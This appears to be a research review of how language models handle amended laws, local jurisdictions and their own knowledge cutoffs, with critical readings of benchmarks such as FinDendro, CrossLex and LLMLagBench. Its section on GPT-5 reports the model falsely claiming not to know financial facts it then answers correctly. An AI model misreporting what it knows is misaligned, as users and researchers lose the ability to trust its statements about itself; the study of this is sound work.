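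However, those twenty are the easiest of the older cases. On ten cases about damages and contract terms, ChatGPT scored 80%, Perplexity 70% and Meta AI 60%. Each got only one more answer right than on the amendments. Over all fifty older cases, they scored 92%, 80% and 72%. With only ten amendment cases, none of the three gaps between these scores and the amendment scores is statistically significant by Fisher's exact test.

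The ten cases also don't all test the amendments. John and colleagues label one a control, and another depends on a 1954 Supreme Court judgment. A third concerns whether the 2018 Act applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that judgment in late 2024, so the correct answer is that the question is unsettled. A model could get this wrong because its training data ends before the recall.

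The systems made twelve errors on these ten cases, and the paper describes two of them. Meta AI treated the question about earlier contracts as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. Perplexity had to decide whether a buyer who hired a third party without first notifying the seller could recover the cost. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity referred to a "7-day cure period", which doesn't exist. Because Perplexity invented this rule, the error isn't evidence that old law displaced the new. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for office-holders, between a past holder and someone who never held the office. John and colleagues write that Meta AI frequently applied pre-amendment rules, but give no count.

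Search makes the cause of a stale answer harder to identify, because the answer could come from an old web page instead of the model's memory. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, and John and colleagues tested the other two systems through their consumer apps without separating memory from retrieval. The one prompt they publish in full also refers to "the amended Specific Relief Act", so the system didn't have to recall that the law had changed.

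John and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the older law because older judgments far outnumber texts on the amendments. They call this "precedent overfitting", and add that they can't establish it as the cause because they could not observe the models' weights or the ranking of search results.

The systems' stated confidence gave users little warning of wrong answers. Across the 60 cases, Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on all 19 of its wrong answers, ChatGPT on 4 of 7, and Perplexity on 9 of 14. The prompt may have raised these ratings by telling each system to rule as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

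### From office-holders to statutes

Old and new information may conflict more for law than for office-holders. Few articles written after a change of president name the predecessor as the current president. But after an amendment, courts continue to decide older disputes under the old rule, sometimes for years, and state it in their judgments as the governing law. As a result, even recent training data contains many correct statements of the old rule.

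But the largest legal experiment on this question found a preference for newer law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Some cases fell under the Civil Code of 2021 and others under the statutes it replaced. Every model scored above 70% on the Civil Code cases and below 25% on the others. Between 69 and 94% of the errors, weighted by case, came from applying the Code where earlier law governed.

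The models knew about the earlier law. When shown a provision, they could tell whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute 88 to 100% of the time. A hint about how laws apply over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from 13–15% to 47–50%. As in the office-holder study, the models had relevant knowledge that they didn't use without help from the prompt, but here they neglected the older rule. The volume of old text can't be the only factor, because the replaced statutes included a Contract Law that courts had applied in two decades of judgments.

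Both results would make sense if a model tends to answer as though it were some default year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* estimates that year by having models complete phrases like "In 2021 there" and checking whether the verb is in the past tense. Llama 3.1 8B switches away from the past tense at 2022, although its training data runs to December 2023. A model that answers as of 2022 would apply China's 2021 Code to older disputes but miss an amendment from 2023. This is speculative, and it wouldn't explain errors about India's 2018 amendments.

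A date in the question can help only if the model connects dates with versions of the law. In *LexKairos*, models had to name from memory the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given day. GPT-5.4 was right 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B was right 13% of the time. Many legal changes also do not simply replace one correct answer with another. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), another legal benchmark, includes later acts that displace only part of the earlier rules, corrections of errors in a published text, and extensions of laws that were about to expire.

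A legal test of the same effect should therefore begin with amendments that changed one short answer to another, such as 30 days to 60, and that took effect well before the model's cutoff. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) has roughly suitable data. Law students identified significantly revised provisions in three Chinese statutes, across 13 amended versions from 2000 to 2025, and the dataset records when each provision was in force.

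The test would then have to establish that the model knows the new rule, using a different prompt from the one that later tests recovery. It could ask what the amending act changed and require the model to give the right figure in its own words several times in a row. With search switched off, the model would next answer three versions of the same legal question, one without a date, one with facts dated after the amendment, and one with facts dated before it. The version with earlier facts is necessary because a cue that simply pushes the model towards newer law would appear to work on the version with later facts. The scoring would need to separate answers that give the old rule, answers that give the new rule, and all other answers.

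Such a test would also have to be large. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 7% of all office-holder records passed the filter and were in conflict. If the rate is the same for amended provisions, finding fifty conflict cases would require testing more than 700 provisions.

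## The same legal problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

The correct answer to a legal question depends on the place as well as the date. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 100 everyday legal problems for each of three cities, and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The models date from late 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so these rates don't describe current models. The differences between cities are still useful because they may show why models get local law wrong.

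### One problem, three legal systems

To compare a model's knowledge of the law in different cities, Curran and colleagues use functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. For example, every city has some answer to how long a landlord may keep a deposit, whichever statute contains it. Scores from testing the model on each city's tenancy statute wouldn't be comparable, because the statutes differ in length and coverage. California's rules for landlords are in its Civil Code, while New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has a separate Residential Tenancies Act.

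They took the problems from r/legaladvice, a forum on Reddit, and chose 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a short set of facts with one question and removed terms that gave away the place, such as "DMV". Each prompt then named a city and asked for an answer, a precise reference to a supporting law, and a summary of that law. A model could also reply that no written law applied. Curran and colleagues mention no search tool, so the models presumably answered from memory.

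The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and kept the most common reply, which gave 900 answers. Two of the researchers, both lawyers, checked the summaries against the cited provisions. A summary that got most of the essentials right counted as a minor error, as did a California deposit answer whose reference was one subsection off. Anything worse counted as a major error.

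The lawyers graded the summary of the law, not the advice. In one Sydney case, a defendant is thinking of fleeing before a final court date. The model answered that the court could decide the case in the defendant's absence and issue a warrant, but it cited a section that lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court after losing parole. This is a major error even if the advice is correct. Only 0.5% of all answers cited a law that didn't exist, so the typical error was citing the wrong section of a real statute or summarizing the statute incorrectly.

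### Error rates by city and model

The table shows the percentage of answers with any error, followed by the percentage with a major error.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% / 13% | 58% / 40% | 55% / 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% / 25% | 57% / 36% | 65% / 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% / 34% | 49% / 36% | 63% / 54% |
| All three | 45% / 24% | 55% / 37% | 61% / 46% |

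Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the error rate were the same in every city. For the three models together, the differences between cities were significant for all errors (χ² = 14.99) and for major errors (χ² = 32.07), both with p below 0.001. This pooled test treats the three models' answers to one problem as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When each model was tested separately, major errors still differed significantly by city for all three, but total errors did so only for Claude. There is stronger evidence that Los Angeles differs from the other two cities than there is for the order of London and Sydney, which, compared alone, give p of about 0.12 for all errors and 0.03 for major ones.

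Both lawyers labelled 201 of the graded answers, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.66. Researchers usually call this level of agreement substantial, but the lawyers still disagreed often enough that a gap of a few points between two models means little.

Gemini's error rates are misleadingly low. It replied 75 times that no written law applied, while the other two models together did so 11 times on the same problems. The lawyers didn't grade these replies as right or wrong, and some of Gemini's may well have wrongly denied that a law applied. The ungraded replies still count in the total, which lowers the error rate. Without them, Gemini made errors in 71% of its answers, compared with 56% for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o. Leaving them out for all three models raises the rates for the cities to 50%, 61% and 68%, in the same order as before.

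The right law may also have been easier to name for Los Angeles. The models cited 37 different laws for it, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, because California gathers much of its law into a few large codes. A model that names the California Family Code for a custody question has probably found the right statute, while for London it has to choose among several acts. The problems may favour Los Angeles too, since removing an American term such as "DMV" from a post doesn't change the fact that its writer had an American problem.

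Neither of these advantages explains the pattern within Sydney. On employment, the models made errors in 41% of answers for Sydney and 43% for Los Angeles. On housing, the rates were 79% for Sydney and 55% for Los Angeles. Australian employment law is mostly federal, while each state has its own tenancy law. Of the Sydney answers, 39% of the 33 that cited the federal Fair Work Act had an error, compared with all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy act.

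Housing was the hardest subject in every city, so part of this contrast comes from the subject rather than the level of government. But the error rate was 37 points higher for housing than for employment in Sydney, compared with 12 points higher in Los Angeles and 13 in London. The models seem to have been about as accurate on Australian federal law as on Californian law, and much less accurate on the law of New South Wales.

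### Repeated answers as a warning sign

Curran and colleagues also counted how many of the ten replies to each prompt were word-for-word identical. Answers that were repeated more often contained fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.891 for all errors and −0.939 for major errors, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with each additional identical reply. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at about −0.6, and not significant at the 5% level.

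These figures are less useful for judging a single answer. The published values are consistent with a correlation calculated across groups of answers, comparing the error rate among answers that appeared once with the rate among those that appeared twice, and so on. If so, a correlation near −1 means that the error rate falls steadily as answers appear more often, but not that it falls far. A decline from 60% to 50% in even steps would also give −1. Exact matching also treats a correct answer in slightly different words as a different answer.

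Asking the question repeatedly also wouldn't expose a wrong rule that the model has learned well. A model might give Norland's old notice period, thirty days, ten times out of ten. Users have good reason to look up the statute when the answers differ, but they still need to when all ten agree.

### Rules from the wrong jurisdiction

An answer that is wrong for one place may be correct for another. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can detect this, using the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

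Some wrong options in the test are the correct rule in one of the other two places. A model that picks the German rule for a Californian case has probably confused the two systems, while a model that picks a rule found in none of the three places has made some other mistake. The full set has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, in three formats. The model either judges the case for one named place, picks the option that gives the correct outcome for all three places, or matches each place to a conclusion from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models that were current in mid-2026.

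| Model | One place | All three in one option | Matching each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often know the rules but fail to match each one to the right legal system. The low matching scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are doubtful evidence for this. GPT-5.6 got each place right 47 to 51% of the time and all three right 44% of the time. If these figures come from the same questions, it got all three places wrong in at least 42% of them. Swapping two legal systems wouldn't explain those failures, because the model would still get the third one right.

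The researchers' selection method adds to the doubt. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all agreed on the answer without seeing the key, and legal reviewers then checked it. The successors of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed more than half of the matching questions, and it would be strange if they did so because they confused the laws. A problem with the answer format seems at least as likely, though we can't tell from the published scores.

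The same selection removed questions on which strong models disagreed, so the near-perfect scores for one place are less meaningful. China, California and Germany also have large bodies of published law, so success there doesn't show that models now know the tenancy law of New South Wales. Small models still score unevenly across the three places. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 95% on Chinese law, 90% on Californian law and 57% on German law.

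A model may also apply the wrong country's law because the user didn't name one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics that named no place, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of the English replies and China's rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Without that instruction, the American-made models used American rules in 29% of their English replies, and otherwise mostly compared several countries or stayed general.

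Wang and Suresh can't tell whether training data, later training or hidden settings cause this. The result doesn't explain the errors about Sydney, because those prompts named the city. But it shows which law an English-language model is likely to use if it ignores the place or gives it too little weight.

### Whether retrieval evens out the differences between states

Unemployment insurance in the United States is useful for comparing places because every state must regulate the same basic issues under a common federal scheme. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor regularly compile the differences. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 compilation into questions and tested several smaller models of the time on the yes-or-no ones, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law. They scored the answers for each state by F1, which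 is high only if most of a model's "yes" answers are correct and it finds most of the cases where "yes" is correct.

Without retrieval, the average score ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. When the models received passages from the state's own statutes and regulations, it ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Retrieval raised scores overall but did not narrow the gap between the best and worst states, which was 0.27 without it and 0.29 with it. Smaller states generally gained more (r = −0.40 between population and gain). Idaho, for example, gained 0.30, while California gained only 0.05. We would expect this pattern if the models already knew more about the larger states.

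However, F1 is a poor measure for comparing states because it depends on how often the correct answer is "yes". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.75 in a state where 60% of the correct answers are "yes", and 0.57 where 40% are. Some of the difference in scores between states may therefore be unrelated to what the models had learned or read.

The answer key also has gaps, and they are larger for some states than for others. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used the same questions to test STARA, a statutory research system that some of them had helped develop, and two commercial products. STARA scored 83%, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw AI 58%. Afane and colleagues then checked all 181 cases in which STARA had answered "yes" but the answer in the key was "no". STARA was right in 135 of them, and the Department's lawyers had missed a provision. Correcting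 the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers didn't check the commercial products' answers as thoroughly, so this figure isn't comparable with those products' scores. The key omitted none of the provisions STARA found in Arizona or Kentucky, but it omitted nine in Michigan, where the benchmark has only 31 questions, so a model that read Michigan's law correctly would have lost marks.

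STARA cited the wrong state in only two of the 181 cases, probably because it works through one state's code at a time. Another 44 cases were errors of reasoning, and many of these came from expired rules that are still printed in the code. For example, STARA reported that Michigan calculates benefits from weekly wages, but the paragraph it relied on covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. Choosing the version in force wouldn't remove this paragraph, because it is still part of the current text. It was also unclear from the question whether expired rules counted.

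STARA also missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, which deal with part-time job searches in regulations or policy documents, because it searched only statutes in this test. Even a system that reads well can therefore do worse in states that put their rules in material its search doesn't cover. Afane and colleagues' overall scores don't show how large the remaining differences between states are.

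### Three explanations of a wrong local answer

A model may give a wrong local answer because its training included little text about the local rule, because it carried over a rule from a larger jurisdiction, or because it learned a local rule that has since changed. These causes can occur together. A model that saw too little text to learn the right rule may give a borrowed or outdated one instead.

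Suppose that Norland has a larger neighbour, Sudland, which requires 90 days' notice. For a notice given in September 2025, the correct answer in Norland is 60 days. An answer of 30 suggests that the model remembered Norland's old law, 90 suggests that it borrowed Sudland's law, and 45 suggests neither. If Sudland also required 30 days, an answer of 30 would not show which of the two had happened. Legal systems with a shared history, such as those of England and Australia, probably produce many such cases.

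We can't tell from Curran and colleagues' grades whether a wrong answer described a rule from another jurisdiction or an outdated rule, because the lawyers compared each summary only with the provision it cited. Nearly all the cited laws existed, but a model can name the New South Wales act and then describe a Californian rule. If the researchers release the answers and grades, as they have promised, someone could compare the 32 wrong answers about the New South Wales act with earlier versions of the act and with the Californian and English rules on the same points.

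CrossLex can identify rules borrowed from another jurisdiction, but it has no separate category of wrong options for outdated rules, and Yang and colleagues' scores don't show which wrong options the models chose. The German questions about amended statutes distinguish old law from new, but they cover only one country, so they can't identify borrowed rules. STARA's errors are easier to classify because each answer cites a provision that a reader can check, but STARA uses retrieval, so its errors reveal little about what a model remembers.

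The evidence for a shortage of training text is indirect. Curran and colleagues point out that California has 39 million people and New South Wales 8 million, and the gains from retrieval in smaller American states also fit the idea that smaller places have less text about their law. But the law that applies in London covers about 60 million people in England and Wales, and the models made more errors about it than about California's. The amount of training text about each place's law would be a better measure than population, but outsiders can't count it for these three models.

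## GPT-5 denying facts it can answer

None of the legal experiments so far checked whether a model that declined a question could have answered it. The most direct test comes from finance. Qian and colleagues asked six models about 2,226 dated facts on the American economy, and OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right value for 61% of the facts it had said it didn't know.

FinDendro is a benchmark for researchers who test forecasting methods on past events. A model that remembers how those events turned out will look like a good forecaster. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model which outcomes it knows and testing it only on the rest, but that works only if its claims of ignorance are accurate.

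### Four prompts for each fact

The facts date from January 1999 to September 2026. They include monthly figures such as inflation, unemployment and the price of oil, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the decisions of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise, lower or keep its interest rate. Each model answers four separate prompts about every fact. For inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, they work as follows:

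1. The value question asks what inflation was and offers 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
2. The recall question offers each value twice, with a claim to know it or a claim not to.
3. The prediction question asks the model to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome.
4. The dated prediction adds an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer accordingly.

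The accuracy scores cover only the 1,340 facts that remain after the controls for unchanged values, and guessing gives about 27% on these.

### What the models knew and what they claimed

The table shows each model's accuracy on the value question, how often it claimed knowledge on the recall question, and its accuracy on the facts it claimed to know and on those it said it didn't. The claim rate covers all 2,226 facts, and the other columns cover the 1,340 controlled ones.

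| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was not far above chance. Their claims also gave little indication of which answers were right. Qwen3-8B was only seven points more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on those it said it did not know.

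For the larger models, the first two columns make the underclaiming look worse than it was, because the accuracy figures include lucky guesses. Suppose that a model always answers correctly when it knows a fact, and otherwise guesses with a success rate of g. If it knows a share k of the facts, its accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.76 and a guessing rate of 0.27, so it could recall about 67% of the controlled facts without guessing. The paper's other figures imply that it claimed to know about 45% of them, so it underclaimed by about 22 percentage points, not the 38 that the table suggests. The same calculation gives 37% recalled and 36% claimed for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 32% and 29% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B could recall about 22% but claimed to know 52%.

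By these estimates, only GPT-5 clearly knows more than it claims to, although Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the frontier models do. The number of facts DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know was about right, but it was often wrong about which ones it knew. It answered correctly on only 65% of the facts it claimed to know, and on 48% of those it claimed not to know.

GPT-5 was right on 95% of the values it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't know. Part of this gap is due to dates, because GPT-5 said it didn't know nearly everything after its cutoff, where it could only guess. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same periods, the gap was 18 percentage points for GPT-5, 39 for GPT-4o and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

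### How many of GPT-5's disclaimers were false

Under Qian and colleagues' rule, GPT-5's effective cutoff for these facts is the end of the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. Of the 1,109 controlled facts up to that point, GPT-5 disclaimed about 510 (46%). It answered the value question correctly for about 383 of those (75%).

Some of these correct answers must have been guesses. If guesses succeed 27% of the time, GPT-5 knew (0.75 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 66%, of the 510 facts, so about 335 of its disclaimers were false.

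The 231 facts from after the cutoff give another estimate of the guessing rate. GPT-5 denied knowing nearly all of them but got 33% right, perhaps because it could sometimes extrapolate a trend. At that guessing rate, it knew about 320 of the 510.

Both estimates assume that GPT-5 either knew a value or had no information about it. But it might have remembered roughly how high a share price was in early 2021 and used this to rule out some options. If it could always rule out two of the four, its guesses would be right half the time, and it would have known around 255 of the values. Even on this generous assumption, half of its disclaimers were false.

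The other models made far fewer false disclaimers. An estimated 180 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 632 disclaimers were false, compared with about 40 of 555 for GPT-4o and 9 of 156 for Llama-3.3-70B, using each model's accuracy after its cutoff as its guessing rate. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that GPT-4o usually didn't know the values it disclaimed.

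GPT-5's false disclaimers don't seem to come from a mistaken belief about its cutoff. Its claims of knowledge end in the same quarter as its knowledge, and it also disclaimed much older facts. For example, it said it didn't know Chevron's closing share price for January 2006, then gave the correct $59.38 as its best guess. The disclaimer in FinDendro reads "I do not know this value" and doesn't mention a cutoff, so the benchmark measures false claims of ignorance in general and can't show how often a model wrongly says a fact is too recent for it to know.

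Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error and overstated how recent its knowledge was. Its accuracy fell to around chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it continued to claim knowledge at a substantial rate until the first quarter of 2023, closer to its stated cutoff of December 2023. The seven-quarter gap stayed at six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds that define the two end dates. The result for GPT-4o is less stable, because the same change widened its gap from one quarter to six.

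### Share prices and interest-rate decisions

GPT-5 understated its knowledge most on share prices. It picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. If a quarter of its guesses were right, it knew roughly 45% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 49% of prices and claimed to know 2%, and GPT-4o was right on 33% and claimed to know none.

The gap between accuracy and claim rate nearly disappeared for most of the four larger models on Federal Reserve decisions. Their accuracy ranged from 4 points above the claim rate to 16 points below it. Of the facts in the benchmark, these decisions most resemble legal rules, because an official body adopts them on a known date and publishes them, and newspapers report the result in words as well as numbers. Models might therefore falsely deny knowing a well-known amendment less often than they do a share price.

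However, this comparison has weaknesses. A model that claims to know a decision and answers "unchanged" is right in 78% of months, whereas the accuracy score gives the rarer increases and decreases equal weight. Similar overall rates also don't show that the decisions the model claimed to know were the ones it got right. The model also had only three outcomes to choose from, while a question about a notice period or a tax rate usually needs an exact number. In that respect, many legal questions are more like the questions about share prices.

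### What happens when the prompt declares an earlier date

On the prediction question, GPT-5 said it already knew the outcome in 39% of cases. When it was told to answer as of an earlier date, this fell to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. With the same instruction, claims of knowledge also fell from 63% to 0% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o, but rose from 37% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point for each of the four models.

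In one of these prompts, GPT-5 had to assume the date was 31 December 2020 and predict Intel's closing price for January 2021. It said it didn't know the outcome and predicted $55.51, which was exactly right. For facts up to its cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those predictions were correct. For later facts, its accuracy was 39%.

These denials are weaker evidence of false disclaimers than the denials on the recall question. Nobody could have known January's closing price on 31 December, so a model that follows the instruction should choose "I do not know the outcome". The result still shows how easily a prompt can change whether a model claims to know something. Two short sentences in the prompt removed nearly all of GPT-5's claims to know the outcome, although it could still pick the right values just as well.

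A declared date can also make a model switch to an older answer when one is available. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) instructed three models to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who the American president was, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For instance, a model with a simulated cutoff in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff.

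Forecasting experiments fall between these results. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models forecast events from before their cutoffs more accurately than events from after them, and the instruction closed 48% of that gap. The rest of the gap shows that the models weren't forecasting as if they were really ignorant, even though their written reasoning rarely mentioned events from 2023 onward.

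A date can even lead a model to use knowledge from its training. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models real economic data labelled with the wrong date and asked for forecasts. The six 2026-generation models he tested made more pessimistic forecasts when the false date fell in a crisis, as if they were drawing on knowledge of what had happened then.

A new law usually replaces an older rule, which a model can give as its answer instead. If the date in a prompt is February 2025, before Norland's parliament adopted the longer notice period, the model may give the old period of 30 days, say it doesn't know what will apply in September, or give the new period of 60 days and call it a prediction. A test that recorded only disclaimers would miss the answers that give the old period.

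### Recognising a value and recalling it

Picking a value from a list is easier than producing it from memory. If GPT-5 remembered only that Intel's shares traded in the mid-fifties in early 2021, it could probably pick $55.51 from four prices spaced about a month's typical change apart. But it couldn't have given the price to the cent, so "I do not know this value" would be a fair answer. GPT-5 may also say "I know" only when it is almost certain, which would fit its 95% accuracy on the values it says it knows. It would then deny knowing a value even if its answer had a 75% chance of being right.

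FinDendro can't rule this out, because it always offers options when testing for values and never has the model estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. It also collected only one answer to each prompt, so it can't show that GPT-5 would reliably pick a particular value. It does establish that the disclaimed facts, as a group, were far from unknown to GPT-5, so a researcher would be badly wrong to take "I do not know" to mean that the model could only guess.

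Other studies have tested recall more directly. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, report that models recall exact economic and financial values from before their cutoffs. (Lopez-Lira and Tang also co-wrote FinDendro.) Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models knew some recent statistics precisely but did worse on older ones. The models also mixed up first estimates with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for earlier and later periods. A model with such imprecise memory could often pick the right value from a list but fail to recall it exactly.

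In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked newer models for companies' quarterly earnings per share without offering multiple-choice options. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable figure 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after the decline ended. An answer counted if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger, so a guess could count, which helps explain the 31%. The models had to give a number, so this part of the study doesn't show whether Sol would have claimed to know the answer.

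Li and colleagues measured abstention separately, using four-option questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. Each model answered 1,800 questions three times when it had to choose one of the four options, and three times when "IDK" (I don't know) was available as a fifth option.

| Model | Correct when forced to choose | Chose "IDK" when allowed | Correct when it answered anyway |
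|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, attempted fewer than 4% of the questions. Its answers when forced to choose suggest that it knew about 38% of them, assuming that guesses are right 25% of the time. That rate is reasonable because four older models that could not have learned these facts scored close to it. Many of Astra's abstentions were still justified, since the benchmark puts the end of Astra's financial knowledge at June 2026 and the questions continue to September.

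These results suggest that false disclaimers did not end with GPT-5, and the facts tested were recent for the models, as a new law would be. But the prompt told the models to choose "IDK" only if the "available information" was insufficient. A model without search could take this to mean the information in the prompt, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have done in the German experiment. Astra's abstentions may therefore reflect how it interpreted the instruction as well as how it assessed its own knowledge.

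Evidence from other subjects is thinner. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) calls the problem "over-abstention on answerable questions" and describes models that answered "the answer is unknown" when asked how many passengers a Singapore Airlines aircraft can carry. This single example can't show how common the problem is or whether those models could have given the number.

### The same test for amended laws

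Norland's amendment, which raised the notice period from 30 to 60 days, could be one item in a legal version of FinDendro. The test would work as follows:

1. Collect several hundred amendments that replaced one number with another, some from before the model's stated cutoff and some from after it. Record when each text became public and when it took effect.
2. Describe a case that falls under the new rule and ask for the number. Offer the new number, the old one and two plausible alternatives.
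3. In a separate prompt, offer each number with three different claims: that the model knows the rule, that it doesn't know it, or that the rule is past its knowledge cutoff.
4. Ask for the number without options, several times, and ask how likely the model thinks its answer is to be right.
5. Repeat the third step with an instruction to assume an earlier date.

The third claim would fill a gap in FinDendro by separating disclaimers about the cutoff from other disclaimers. The fourth step would distinguish recalling a value from recognising it. If a model says it doesn't know the notice period but writes "60 days" every time it has to answer, its disclaimer is false by any reasonable standard. If it can only pick 60 from a list, the disclaimer is easier to defend. The probability the model gives its answer would help show whether it applies a strict standard for "I know" or judges its own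 knowledge poorly. A model that gives its answers a 75% chance of being right, and is right 75% of the time, estimates its accuracy well even if it calls those answers guesses.

The test should also include some rules that haven't changed, so that a model can't score well by always avoiding the number it has memorized best.

Correcting for guessing would need care, because a model that has learned only the old law will usually pick the old number and score below 25% on four-option questions. Amendments made after the cutoff would show its real guessing rate, provided their texts weren't public before the cutoff. Suppose a model denies knowing 100 amendments from before its cutoff but answers 40 correctly. If its guessing rate is 25%, it had learned about 20 of them. If the rate is 10%, as measured on amendments it can't have learned, the estimate rises to about 33.

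A hundred amendments that the model says it doesn't know about would be enough to detect a large effect. A model guessing at random would get 25 right on average, and would get more than 35 right only about one time in a hundred. Detecting smaller effects or comparing areas of law would require more amendments.

A stricter test could also ask for details that the model could supply only from memory. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) does this for past events by asking for a final score or a date, for example. For an amendment, the test could ask for the amending act's name and publication date, which a researcher could check in the official gazette. This would also catch fabricated citations. But a model may have learned the 60-day period from a newspaper without ever learning the act's title, so failing to name the act wouldn't make its disclaimer true.

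The declared date in the last step has to come before the amendment became public, not just before it took effect. The gazette published the amendment in March, so a lawyer in Norland could have known on 30 June 2025 that the notice period would be 60 days from July. A model that claimed to know the new rule as of that date would be right. If the declared date were in early 2025, before the bill was public, the same claim would show that the model was ignoring the instruction.

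## Models that misstate their own cutoff date

GPT-5 claimed to know financial facts up to the same quarter in which its knowledge ended, but many models give a wrong date when asked when their training data ends. *LLMLagBench*, published in November 2025, compares the cutoff dates that 23 models gave with the dates their developers reported. Six models gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date. A model that puts its cutoff two years too early might decline questions about law from those two years, wrongly claiming not to know it.

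### How the benchmark finds a break

*LLMLagBench* consists of 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. To build it, researchers at the University of Lodz sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped them by story and had a DeepSeek model draft some 8,400 questions. They then hand-picked the questions that nobody could have answered before the event. For example, they kept a question about the date of an actor's death and rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo.

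Each model gets the same instructions to answer concisely, not speculate, and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. The DeepSeek model compares every answer with a reference answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.81 and 0.83).

An algorithm called PELT then looks for sudden changes in the scores. It puts them in date order, divides them into segments, and chooses the breaks that minimise

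(sum of the segments' costs) + β × (number of breaks).

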